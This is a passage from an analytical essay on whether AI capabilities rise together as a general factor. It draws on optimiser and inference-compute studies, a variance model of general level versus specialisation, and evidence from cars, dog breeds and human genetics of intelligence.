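Muon was ahead on all four tests, as one would expect if the optimiser is a general parameter. Its advantage also extends beyond language. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers, and Muon had the lower error in all 20 paired comparisons that used equal data. With equal time instead, Muon did better on images and AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations take longer.

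The ranking can also change with the amount of data. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once the initial training data is large enough, models that began with AdamW do better after further training than those that began with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per weight.

The differences between good optimisers are small. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned and tested ten of them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The fastest trained models with 100 million weights 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), describes a newer version of Muon that keeps a lead of 20 to 30 percent. Differences this small can make capacities rise together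 slightly, but differences in compute are far larger.

### Inference compute

A developer or user can also give a model more inference compute, the computation it uses to answer a question, by letting it reason for longer or work on a problem for hours. This gives the model more chances to explore alternatives and catch mistakes, which should help with many kinds of problem.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, tested ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks in ten categories, from formal mathematics to games. As the models kept working, the average score rose in every category, and the overall average rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between the first measured interval and the last. But each score was for the model's best solution so far, so extra time could never lower it. The share of models still improving on a typical task also fell, from 83 percent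 in the first interval to 48 percent in the last.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, however, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably make 14 reasoning models more accurate at answering factual questions from memory. It often led them to attempt questions they would otherwise have declined, and many of those answers were wrong. The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that a fixed model with no access to outside sources cannot gain information about the right answer by calculating for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes specially constructed tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, although the same models remained accurate on ordinary arithmetic. Inference compute is therefore a general parameter for problems a model can work out, but a poor one for facts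 it never learned.

### Balanced budgets

Capacities could also correlate because of how developers spend their money. A commenter in an online discussion of whether intelligence has a single dimension compared AI developers with car makers. A car maker with a limited budget chooses a fairly good engine and a fairly good gearbox, because they make a better car than a state-of-the-art engine with a rusty gearbox. Similarly, the easiest way to improve an AI system may be to work on whatever it does worst.

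A simple calculation shows how this would produce a correlation. Suppose that a car's value is its engine quality multiplied by its gearbox quality, and that each unit of quality costs one unit of money. A maker with 10 units gets a value of 16 by spending 8 on the engine and 2 on the gearbox, but 25 by splitting the money evenly. A maker with 20 units also does best with an even split, so both its engine and its gearbox are better than the first maker's. Across makers with different budgets, engine quality and gearbox quality will correlate, even though a good engine does nothing to improve a gearbox.

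The result depends on multiplying the two qualities. If a product's value were their sum, 8 and 2 would be worth as much as 5 and 5, and the maker would have no reason to balance them. Some AI products resemble the car. An agent that manages a software project must understand instructions, write code and notice when something has gone wrong, and a serious weakness in any of these can ruin the whole job. But a company that sells such an agent has little reason to improve its poetry, so the argument applies to abilities that the same product needs. It also requires that weaknesses be easy to fix, but a model may be weak at something because good training data for it is scarce.

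### Capacities that general parameters miss

General parameters can improve only those capacities that a system has the inputs, outputs and training to exercise. Even with a hundred times more compute, a text-only model cannot process a photograph, and a chess engine trained only on chess will not learn French. Such gaps matter less among general-purpose models, because most of them have similar inputs and training data.

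Even among these models, training can favour some capacities over others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable scores for models with 13 billion weights. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the score rose from 3 to 94 percent on difficult mathematics, but only from 15 to 52 percent on a test of broad knowledge. Both scores improved, as expected if the models share a general parameter, but at very different rates. The later stages of training contributed to this difference, because they greatly improved mathematics and instruction-following but did much less for knowledge.

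Amodei expects the broad pattern to continue, but he is less certain about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell success from failure, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes. He reports that much of what models learn on checkable tasks already transfers to other tasks, but he says this transfer may not be enough.

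The sceptical essay *There is no IQ for AI* objects that AI systems are becoming less unified, because developers surround the model with tools and other programs. These can improve one capacity without improving others, as a calculator does for arithmetic. One reader of the essay still found it hard to see how language models' capacities could fail to correlate positively, since larger models and more data improve them so consistently. Benchmark scores may or may not confirm this.

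### Animals and neuron counts

Alexander also supports his case by comparing species. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others have found that animals' abilities depend largely on how many neurons they have. Crows and parrots, for example, are clever despite their small brains, which are packed with tiny neurons. If neuron number has this effect in animals with quite different brains, it seems to be a general parameter that does not depend on a shared human design.

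The evidence is weaker than this suggests. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) reports a study in which 83 people read anonymous descriptions of how four wild animals behave. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. Participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals often used tools. This is some evidence that neuron count matters in both birds and primates. But the study covered only four species, and tool use strongly influenced the judgements, so it can't show that many capacities rise together.

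Researchers must also decide which neurons to count. Elephants have more neurons than humans, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. *Neurons And Intelligence* suggests leaving out the cerebellum, which gives humans about 15 billion neurons and elephants about 5 billion. There may be good biological reasons to exclude it, but a count is weaker evidence if researchers choose it because it puts humans first than if they choose it before knowing the ranking. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver concluded that neuron counts roughly match people's intuitions about which species are intelligent, though every measure that is easy to take has exceptions.

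Specialised animals are a greater difficulty. Alexander concedes that birds navigate very well by instinct, and he limits his claim about brain size to abilities that do not depend on specialisation. But specialised abilities are the most likely to weaken a correlation across species, so excluding them makes the remaining abilities look more closely connected. The same restriction on machines would exclude chess engines and leave general-purpose models, for which the case is strongest.

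## When common parameters outweigh differences in design

Critics and defenders can accept most of each other's facts, but they disagree about whether AI systems differ more in general parameters or in allocation. Evolutionary biologists have a model for the same question about animals that specifies when the correlation will be positive.

### Food, offspring and long life

An animal can use food to produce offspring or to keep itself alive. Food used for one can't be used for the other, yet the animals with the most offspring often don't die youngest. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why by separating acquisition, the amount of food an animal gets, from allocation, how the animal divides that food. Suppose one animal gets 10 units of food and uses 6 for offspring and 4 for survival, while another gets 20 and uses 9 for offspring and 11 for survival.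 The second animal has more offspring and also lives longer, even though either animal could have had more offspring only by living a shorter life. Across the population, number of offspring and lifespan will correlate positively if animals differ mainly in how much food they get, and negatively if they differ mainly in how they divide it.

A trade-off between two traits can stay hidden even when every organism has the same total resources. Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003), in *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*, modelled organisms that divide their resources in stages. A plant might divide 100 units between growth and reproduction, then divide the reproductive share between seeds and pollen. Suppose some plants give 40 units to reproduction and others 60, and all split this share almost evenly. Those that give 60 will have more seeds and more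 pollen, so the two will correlate positively even though they compete for the same resources. In the model, the sign of the correlation depended mainly on whether organisms varied more in the early division or the later one.

But traits that share a fixed total cannot all correlate positively with one another. Growth, seeds and pollen always add up to 100, so at least one pair must correlate negatively, and here the plants with more seeds and pollen grow less. Similarly, an AI developer might divide a budget between text and images, then divide the text share between mathematics and programming. Across such developers, mathematics and programming could correlate positively while both correlate negatively with drawing. This supports Richardson's complaint about the SAT that a correlation between two closely related capacities is a poor guide to more distant ones.

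### A version with two tasks

The simplest version of the model for AI has two tasks. Each system has a general level, *b*, and a degree of specialisation, *s*. It scores *b* + *s* on task A and *b* − *s* on task B, so a positive *s* means that the system is better at A. Suppose that *b* and *s* vary independently from system to system. The variance of each score is then Var *b* + Var *s*. The covariance, which measures how far the two scores vary together, is Var *b* − Var *s*, because differences in *b* move both scores the same way while differences in *s* move them in opposite ways. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

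*r* = (Var *b* − Var *s*) / (Var *b* + Var *s*).

If the variance of *b* is 4 and that of *s* is 1, the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6. If the variances are swapped, it is −0.6. The table shows four systems for each case, with the score on task A first.

| | General levels differ more | Specialisations differ more |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 13 and 11 | 13 and 9 |
| System 2 | 11 and 13 | 9 and 13 |
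| System 3 | 9 and 7 | 11 and 7 |
| System 4 | 7 and 9 | 7 and 11 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The scores on each task are 7, 9, 11 and 13 in both columns. Only the pairing of scores differs, so nobody could tell the two populations apart by looking at one task at a time.

In these terms, the critics hold that a shared design keeps Var *s* small among people, so differences in *b*, such as those from mutational load, dominate. Engineers can make *s* vary far more. Defenders reply that differences in compute make *b* vary far more too. Both claims could be true, in which case the correlation would depend on the ratio of the two variances. A correlation of 0.4, about the highest among the four short tests in the British health study, requires *b* to have 2.3 times the variance of *s*.

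If a few leading companies spend similar sums on training, *b* will vary little among their best models, so modest differences in what the companies train for could make the correlation low or negative. Adding hundreds of smaller and older models would increase Var *b* and could make the correlation strongly positive.

The formula cannot show what *b* is. Any two scores with equal variances fit this form if *b* is half their sum and *s* is half their difference. A positive correlation therefore means that *b* varies more than *s*, but *b* might be a single resource like compute or, as in Thomson's model, the total of many unrelated abilities.

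### More tasks, and transfer between them

With only two tasks, any specialisation in one counts fully against the other. With more tasks, a system can pay for an advantage in one through small losses on many others. Suppose there are *n* tasks, that each system's specialisations add up to zero, and that no task is special. The correlation between any two tasks is then

*r* = (Var *b* − Var *s* / (*n* − 1)) / (Var *b* + Var *s*).

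With variances of 1 and 4, the correlation is −0.6 for two tasks, −0.2 for three, 0 for five and 0.12 for eleven. If *b* doesn't vary at all, the correlation for three tasks is −0.5, as with the chess engine, the self-driving car and the translation program. Specialisation alone therefore cannot produce strong negative correlations among many capacities, and a fairly small common influence can make the typical correlation positive.

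This helps the defenders less than it might seem. If two tasks correlate at 0.12, a system's score on one accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the variance in the other. Even a weak positive correlation would therefore be enough for the critics to show that skill at programming is poor evidence of skill at persuasion.

The model also leaves out transfer, where learning one task helps with another. Transfer can be added by letting each system gain, on each of two tasks, a fraction *k* of the score it would otherwise have had on the other. Task A's score becomes (1 + *k*)*b* + (1 − *k*)*s*, and task B's becomes (1 + *k*)*b* − (1 − *k*)*s*. Transfer therefore magnifies differences in general level (*b*) and shrinks differences in specialisation (*s*). If *b* has a variance of 1 and *s* a variance of 4, a *k* of one third raises the correlation from −0.6 to 0, and a *k* of one half raises it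 to 0.38. If learning one task interferes with the other, *k* is negative and the correlation falls. Amodei's report that training on checkable tasks already helps with others matters to the dispute because enough transfer would make capacities correlate even among systems that developers had trained for quite different things.

The model also simplifies by assuming that *b* and *s* are independent. Wealthy developers might favour programming, for example, because companies pay well for it. In the two-task version, such a link between *b* and *s* strengthens the correlation, whether positive or negative, but its sign still depends only on whether *b* or *s* varies more. A more serious limitation is that the model adds *b* and *s*, so a high enough general level can make up for any specialisation, which is not true of systems that lack a capacity entirely.

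### Why living things may differ more in acquisition

The biologist David Houle gave a reason to expect large differences in *b* among organisms. In *Genetic Covariance of Fitness Correlates* (1991), he argued that the sign of a genetic correlation, the degree to which the genetic influences on two traits are the same, depends on how many genes affect acquisition and how many affect allocation. As Worley and colleagues explain the argument, many traits affect how well an organism gets resources. An animal with poor eyesight, slow legs or a weak immune system will probably get less food. Fewer genes are likely to affect how it divides that food between any two uses.

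If, for example, 80 genes affect acquisition, 20 affect allocation between two traits, and each gene adds the same amount of variance, the two-task formula gives a genetic correlation of 0.6. Many pairs of traits can correlate positively at once because the same 80 genes affect every pair, while each pair may have its own small set of allocation genes.

Houle's argument depends on mutations arising without regard to their effects, so that the more genes affect acquisition, the more mutations will affect it too. Developers, by contrast, choose what to change. A company that wants a better programming model can collect programming problems and train on them, and that one decision may affect the model's scores more than dozens of small improvements to the training software. Counting the ways AI systems can differ is therefore a poor guide to the correlation among their capacities. Defenders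 have to argue from the size of the differences in compute, data and methods.

### Cars

Engineers design cars for different purposes. In the car data that Shalizi used to illustrate factor analysis, the leading dimension was size. *g, a Statistical Myth* also reports a second dimension, uncorrelated with size, which runs roughly from minivans to sports cars and on which high price and horsepower go with having few seats. Together the two dimensions described 83 percent of the variance in ten attributes, including engine size, width and turning radius. Cars thus have something like a general level and something like a specialisation, although competing companies designed them.

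This result is neat partly because of the method. Shalizi used principal components, and when he tried strict factor analysis, the size dimension reappeared but the other had no clear meaning. Two dimensions were also too few to explain all the correlations, since fuel economy and horsepower remained related after he allowed for those dimensions. Weight and length are also not capacities, because a longer car is not necessarily better. Even so, the example counts against the idea that varied designs are enough to prevent broad correlations. All the cars have to carry people along roads, which limits how much their designs can differ, and general-purpose AI models may be alike for a similar reason.

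### Dogs bred for different work

Dog breeds bear more directly on the dispute, because people have bred them for different abilities and researchers have tested those abilities. Some of the specialisation is physical. *Functional tradeoffs in specialization for fighting versus running* (Carrier, 2002) compared greyhounds with pit bulls and found that greyhounds have relatively less muscle in their lower legs. A light lower leg is easier to swing quickly, but a fighting dog may need the extra muscle for strength.

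Breeding has also changed dogs' brains. In *Significant Neuroanatomical Variation Among Domestic Dog Breeds*, Hecht, Smaers and colleagues (2019) compared the volumes of brain regions across breeds. Several networks of regions varied with the breeds' work, such as hunting by sight, hunting by scent or guarding. Most of the change was recent and had occurred separately in individual breeds. Breeds of one species can therefore share a basic brain design but differ in the relative sizes of its regions.

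Tests of dogs' abilities suggest that both kinds of difference matter. A citizen-science project collected results for more than 7,000 purebred dogs from 74 breeds. Dogs with larger brains did better on tests of short-term memory and self-control, which suggests that brain size is a general parameter for at least these two abilities. On other tests, the relationship with brain size varied widely.

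Junttila, Valros and colleagues (2022), in *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability*, tested 1,002 dogs from twelve breeds and a mixed-breed group. One test measured self-control. The dogs could see food inside a transparent cylinder and had to go round to an open end instead of bumping into the side. Another test measured how well they followed human gestures, such as pointing, to find food. The Belgian Malinois was among the best breeds at following gestures and among the worst on the cylinder test. Border collies and Australian shepherds did especially well on the cylinder test. Breeds did not differ significantly in memory or logical reasoning.

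The Malinois did well on one test and poorly on another, but one breed cannot establish a negative correlation. The researchers also had little information about how owners had trained their dogs. Police dogs made up 45 percent of the Malinois, though leaving them out barely changed the breed's cylinder score. More importantly, breeds differed little compared with individual dogs. Breed, age and sex together accounted for about 8 percent of the variance on the cylinder test and 4 percent on the gesture tests.

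Among individual dogs, abilities tend to correlate positively. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs on a range of tasks. Of these dogs, 59 were mixed-breed and the rest came from 33 breeds. The researchers found a common factor behind problem-solving, persistence, memory and two measures of learning. It accounted for 30 percent of the common variance in these five measures, and 28 percent after they removed the effect of age. They had first left out two measures, flexibility and attention to an object, that were not clearly related to the factor, so the remaining abilities look more unified than the whole set was.

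Centuries of breeding for different work have therefore not removed the general factor in dogs. The model predicts this if breeding has added less to Var *s* than other influences add to Var *b*. But dogs are one species, and a greyhound's brain is far more like a pit bull's than a chess engine is like a language model.

### Correlation at one time and improvement over time

All these correlations are across individuals or designs that exist at about the same time, whereas an AI forecast usually concerns improvement from one generation of systems to the next. Abilities can correlate strongly within a generation yet not improve together at all across generations.

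The scores of the four systems in the right-hand column of the table correlate at −0.6. If extra compute raises the general level of each system by 10, their successors score 23 and 19, 19 and 23, 21 and 17, and 17 and 21. The correlation is still −0.6, because adding the same amount to every score does not change how the scores vary. Within each generation, the systems that are better at one task still tend to be worse at the other, but the lowest new score is 17 and the highest old one was 13, so every new system is better at both tasks than any old one.

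If a researcher puts all eight systems into one sample, the correlation becomes 0.73. The general level now has a variance of 26, most of it between generations, while the variance of specialisation is still 4. A strong correlation among models released over several years may therefore reflect progress over those years. It would not show that this year's best model for programming is also the best at persuasion.

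Conversely, a positive correlation among existing systems, even a strong one, does not guarantee that capacities will rise together. Suppose that developers add 10 to every system's score on task A in the left-hand column, where the correlation is 0.6, and nothing to its score on task B. The correlation remains 0.6, although only one capacity has improved.

In animal breeding the two are more closely linked, because breeders choose parents from the animals that already exist. With variances of 4 and 1, parents that score 5 above the mean on task A will, on average, be 4 above it in *b* and 1 above in *s*, and so 3 above on task B. With variances of 1 and 4, they will be 3 below on task B. If their offspring inherit these differences, selecting for A raises scores on B when the tasks are positively correlated and lowers them when the correlation is negative. Dairy farming may be an example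 of the negative case. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service, explains that farmers have selected cows for high milk production and that the most productive cows often have more fertility problems. Cows could have produced more milk by eating more, but they may also have done so by diverting resources from reproduction.

Even in breeding, a correlation between traits can be misleading. Worley and colleagues simulated natural selection on organisms that divide a fixed total of resources in stages. When the organisms differed mainly in the early division, two competing traits could increase together at first, with the trade-off appearing only later. Artificial selection for just one of the traits exposed the trade-off only in some cases.

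AI developers can build new systems as well as choose among existing ones. They can train a model with more compute than any earlier one had, which may improve even abilities that trade off against one another among current models, or they can collect data for a single task and improve little else. An AI system's programming skill could therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive it is compared with its rivals, as critics argue, even if defenders are right that its successor will be better at both.

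## Mutational load and neural efficiency as causes of the human correlation

The third premise of the shared-design argument is that human abilities correlate because people differ in general parameters. Mutational load and neural efficiency are two candidates for these parameters. Either could explain the correlation only if people differ in it enough to change their scores noticeably and those differences affect many abilities at once. Geneticists have learned a great deal about how mutations affect scores, but much less about whether the same mutations affect different abilities.

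### Why everyone carries harmful mutations

Twin and family studies attribute 50 to 80 percent of the variance in intelligence to genes. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* that this seems paradoxical. Natural selection tends to remove genetic differences in any trait it favours, because variants that lead to more surviving children in every generation should spread until everyone has them. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to be healthier and live longer, so one might expect selection to have removed most of the genetic differences in intelligence long ago.

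Mutation-selection balance may resolve the paradox. Errors in copying DNA create new mutations in every generation, and some of them damage genes. If the damage is slight, carriers have nearly as many children as other people, so selection takes many generations to remove the mutation. Harmful mutations therefore accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.

Suppose that each copy of a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring a harmful mutation in each generation, and that carriers have 1 percent fewer surviving children. Selection then removes 1 percent of the existing harmful copies per generation. This balances the new mutations when 1 copy in 1,000 is harmful, because 1 percent of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000. A person with two copies of each of 10,000 such genes will carry 20 harmful mutations on average. Only one person in five acquires a new one, but each mutation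 passes through an average of 100 people before it disappears. If carriers instead had 10 percent fewer surviving children, people would carry only two harmful mutations on average, so the most harmful variants should also be the rarest.

By chance, some people carry more harmful mutations than others. If the average were 20, about two-thirds of people would carry between 16 and 24. In *The evolutionary genetics of personality* (2007), Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that differences in intelligence persist because so many genes affect the brain that new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection can remove them. They argued that selection itself can preserve differences in personality, since being outgoing may help in some surroundings and hurt in others.

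### The search for the mutations

If Penke and his co-authors were right, people with more rare, damaging variants should have lower scores. In the first direct test, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014), Marioni, Penke and colleagues counted rare variants in the protein-coding genes of two groups of people who had taken intelligence tests in childhood and again in old age. The total did not predict their scores at either age. But the chip used in the study detected only some rare variants (about 36,000), and a simple count gives harmless variants as much weight as damaging ones.

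*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* compared 1,409 people with IQs above 170 with 3,253 people from the general population. It found no single variant reliably associated with very high intelligence. Among the weak associations, rare variants were linked to very high intelligence less often than chance would predict, which is slight evidence for the mutational load theory. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, nevertheless suggested that intelligence might be canalised, meaning that brains have evolved to develop in much the same way despite mutations.

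Hill, Penke and colleagues then used relatives to estimate the effect of variants that the chips miss. Strangers who have the same common variants at some point in the genome often have different rare variants nearby, but close relatives inherit long stretches of DNA from the same ancestor, including any rare variants in them. In about 20,000 Scots, many of them related, common variants accounted for 23 percent of the variance in general intelligence. Variants that the chip detected poorly, including rare ones, accounted for another 31 percent. The researchers allowed for similarities between spouses, between siblings and within households, but could not rule out every other environmental similarity, such as cousins going to the same school.

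They checked the result in about 7,000 unrelated people by inferring rarer variants from a reference collection of genomes. Variants with a frequency between 0.1 and 1 percent accounted for 23 percent of the variance, with a margin of error from about 4 to 41 percent. Neither method shows whether the variants raise or lower scores, so neither tests the prediction of mutational load theory that most of the rare ones lower them.

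Later studies of UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults, confirmed the direction. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) looked for extremely rare variants that cut a protein short or probably damage it. People with more of these variants had less education, reacted more slowly and did worse on a short reasoning test. Variants that leave the protein unchanged had no such harmful effect. The researchers also identified eight genes in which variants that cut the protein short worsened at least one of these measures. People with a damaged copy of one of these genes, *KDM5B*, had about a year and a half less schooling than other people, whereas a typical common variant linked to education changes schooling by less than two weeks.

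van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, raised the number of genes to 26. Rare damaging variants lowered reasoning scores in every one, typically by a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one (about 4 to 15 points on the IQ scale). More than a third of the people had never taken the reasoning test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them, such as their education. Those estimates were rough, correlating at 0.46 with real scores where both were available, but including them barely changed the effects of the genes. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, used a measure of general intelligence for 76,783 people without schizophrenia. Damaging variants lowered it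 when they occurred in genes that rarely tolerate damage.

Body symmetry provides indirect evidence about mutational load. The same genes build the left and right sides of the body, so small random differences between them, such as in finger length, suggest that something disturbed development. If mutations disturb development generally, less symmetrical people should have lower intelligence scores. *Smarter people are (a bit) more symmetrical*, a 2010 meta-analysis by George Banks and colleagues, found a correlation between asymmetry and intelligence of between −0.12 and −0.20, so asymmetry accounts for at most 4 percent of the variance. Illness and poor nutrition can also make a body less symmetrical, so the correlation does not measure the effect of mutations alone.

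### How much rare variants matter

The evidence that rare mutations lower scores is now strong, but their total effect may be small, since few people carry any particular one. In Chen and colleagues' study, a score based on common variants accounted for 1.3 percent of the variance in education, and carrying a rare damaging variant for about 0.2 percent. Both figures understate the full genetic contribution, but common variants clearly mattered more. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding genes explain about 1 percent of the variance in adult cognitive performance.

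Malawsky and colleagues also followed children from age 4 to 16 and scored each child's mutational load, giving more weight to genes that selection protects more strongly. At age 4, the effect of protein-disabling variants was about four times as large near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top. The effect then faded, and by 16 it was similar at both ends. The effect of common variants grew over the same years. The researchers suggest that some affected children recover from early health problems, or that the brain compensates for a single damaged gene. Adults also have a general factor, so an influence that weakens during childhood is unlikely to be its main cause.

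Most of the genome does not code for proteins, so rare variants outside the coding regions could add a good deal. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that genetic differences account for. Averaged over 34 traits, common variants supplied 68 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare variants supplied 20 percent. The rare-variant share was largest for education, at about 43 percent of the heritability found by sequencing. For reasoning, sequencing found a heritability of 33 percent, compared with 41 percent from relatives. If rare variants made up the average share of that 33 percent, they would account for about 7 percent of the variance in reasoning scores, far less than Hill and colleagues'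 estimates suggest.

This analysis excluded variants found in fewer than 1 in 10,000 copies of the genome, and the variants Chen and colleagues studied are at least ten times rarer. The gap between the two estimates for reasoning might therefore include the effects of extremely rare mutations, although it is small enough to be due to chance.

Some geneticists conclude that rare variants account for only a small part of heritability. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reviews studies that used different methods and estimates that common variants account for about 85 percent of heritability across a range of traits. Another essay, *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, argues from the strength of selection. Selection can hardly keep a variant rare if it reduces its carriers' number of children by only 1 in 100,000. Among variants with so small an effect, rare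 ones would account for only about 1 percent of the heritability. Their share becomes large only when the reduction exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and the essay reports that the reduction is much smaller for typical variants affecting the brain.

This is a good argument against explaining most differences in intelligence by a balance between mutation and selection. But common variants may still be harmful, because a slightly harmful variant can become common by chance. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* found that the common variants linked to cognitive ability are concentrated in DNA that has changed little during evolution. Changes in such DNA usually do harm, which is why selection has preserved it. Mutational load could therefore include many common variants with tiny effects, though nobody has shown which version of each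 variant is the harmful one.

### From lower scores to correlated scores

Even a large effect of mutations on test scores would not show that mutations make the scores correlate. Mutations that each damage a single ability, like the lesions that Tooby and Cosmides imagined, may only give people different strengths and weaknesses. This can be true even if some people carry more mutations than others. If chance alone determines which mutations each person gets, someone with extra mutations that damage vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have extra ones that damage spatial reasoning.

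Mutations can produce a correlation between abilities in two ways. First, people who carry many mutations that lower one ability may also carry many that lower another. This could happen if people with few mutations tend to have children together. Hill and colleagues found that similarity between partners accounted for 22 percent of the variance in general intelligence, although couples also share surroundings. Second, a single mutation may affect several abilities, which geneticists call pleiotropy. If half the mutations that lower vocabulary also lower spatial reasoning, and vice versa, and all the effects are equal, the parts of the two scores that depend on mutations will correlate at 0.5.

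If mutations account for 1 percent of the variance in each of two scores, they can add at most 0.01 to the correlation between the scores, even if exactly the same mutations affect both. The four short UK Biobank tests correlated with one another at 0.30 to 0.41, so rare variants in protein-coding genes can supply only a tiny part of the human correlation. Rare variants from the whole genome, at 7 percent of the variance, could add up to 0.07. At the 31 percent that Hill and colleagues estimated for poorly detected variants, they could explain nearly all of the correlation. The case for attributing the general factor to rare mutations therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

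Chen and colleagues' eight genes provide some evidence about pleiotropy. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much a truncating variant in each gene changed the three measures. Negative figures for reaction speed mean slower reactions.

| Gene | Reasoning | Reaction speed | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KDM5B* | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| *GIGYF1* | −0.49 | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| *CACNA1A* | −0.82 | −0.35 | −0.21 |
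| *BCAS3* | −0.36 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| *ADGRB2* | −0.62 | −0.16 | −0.66 |
| *RC3H2* | −1.13 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| *ANKRD12* | −0.69 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| *SLC8A1* | too few carriers | −0.20 | −0.99 |

Every estimate is negative. Only *KDM5B* passed the strict statistical test for all three measures, and five of the estimates for reaction speed are too uncertain to rule out no effect. But if none of the genes affected reaction speed, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance of all eight estimates pointing to slower reactions. Damage to one gene therefore seems to affect more than one kind of performance. But the relative sizes of the effects differ widely between genes. A damaged *CACNA1A* lowers reasoning by four times as much as education, while a damaged *ADGRB2* lowers both about equally.

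These genes stood out because their effects were large, so they may affect more abilities than a typical gene does. Carriers' slower reactions may also have a physical cause unrelated to thinking, since carriers of a damaged *KDM5B* have a weaker grip and carriers of a damaged *ANKRD12* are more likely to have a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. Education is also a weak test of whether a gene affects several abilities, because reasoning ability itself helps people stay in school. A better study would give carriers a broad set of tests and see whether damage to each gene lowers every score, but such damage is so rare that even UK Biobank has only a few dozen carriers for most of these genes.

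Experiments on mice can establish causes more directly because researchers create the mutation themselves. Chen and colleagues tested mice with one or two damaged copies of *Kdm5b*, the mouse version of the gene. Both groups did worse than normal mice at remembering a target's location in a maze and at telling a new object from a familiar one. Mice with two damaged copies did worst. One mutation thus impaired two kinds of memory. But the mutant mice also spent more time in the dark half of a box, a sign of anxiety, and an anxious mouse may explore too little to do well on either test.

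### Neural efficiency

A mutation that lowers many abilities must damage something they all depend on. One possibility is neural efficiency, or how much useful processing a brain gets from its tissue, energy or time. If some people's neurons waste less energy or send signals faster, those people might do better at mental tasks in general.

The psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues tested the idea in 1988 by scanning eight men while they solved Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one picks the missing piece of an abstract pattern. The scans measured how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, each region used. The better solvers' brains used less glucose, though Haier had expected them to work harder. The sample was very small, and a person who finds a puzzle easy may need to do less mental work on it. Low glucose use could then be a result of ability rather than its cause.

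In *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009), Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed the many studies that followed and found that more intelligent people often do show less brain activity, mainly in the frontal regions and on tasks of easy or moderate difficulty. On hard tasks the pattern can reverse, perhaps because intelligent people keep working when others give up. The pattern also appears more clearly in men on spatial tasks and in women on verbal ones. These results fit better with people being efficient at the things they are good at than with efficiency being a single property of a person's whole brain, which should lower activity on spatial and verbal tasks alike.

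Measures of brain structure don't depend on how hard someone is trying. Total brain volume correlates with general intelligence at about 0.27, so it accounts for only roughly 7 percent of the variance between people. The volumes of the frontal, parietal and temporal regions each correlate with intelligence about as strongly. If intelligence depended on one region, that region should predict it much better than the whole brain does. The similar correlations suggest that whatever links size to intelligence is spread across the brain.

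The brain's white matter consists of long nerve fibres, whose fatty insulation helps them carry signals quickly. In 2012, Penke and colleagues measured the condition of 12 bundles of these fibres in 420 people in their early seventies. People with one bundle in good condition tended to have the others in good condition too, so white matter has a general factor of its own. This factor accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in general intelligence, apparently because people with healthier white matter processed simple information faster.

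This is close to the evidence required for the third premise, because it identifies a brain-wide property that correlates with general ability. But the people were old, and ageing can damage all the fibres at once while also slowing thought. The same link in young adults would be better evidence about the lifelong correlation. The study was also observational, so it could not show that better white matter makes people more intelligent.

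The neuroscientist Aron Barbey proposes that general intelligence depends on the organisation of the whole brain: how well its networks balance local processing with long-distance connections, and how flexibly they reorganise for a new task. If he is right, one of the quantities that raises or lowers many human abilities is a feature of the brain's layout. Some differences in the design of AI systems could then raise many capacities together, which would complicate the contrast between general parameters and design. But brain scans have so far revealed no single feature that explains much of the difference in intelligence between people, and reviewers still describe the evidence about causes as inconsistent.

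### Animals as a check

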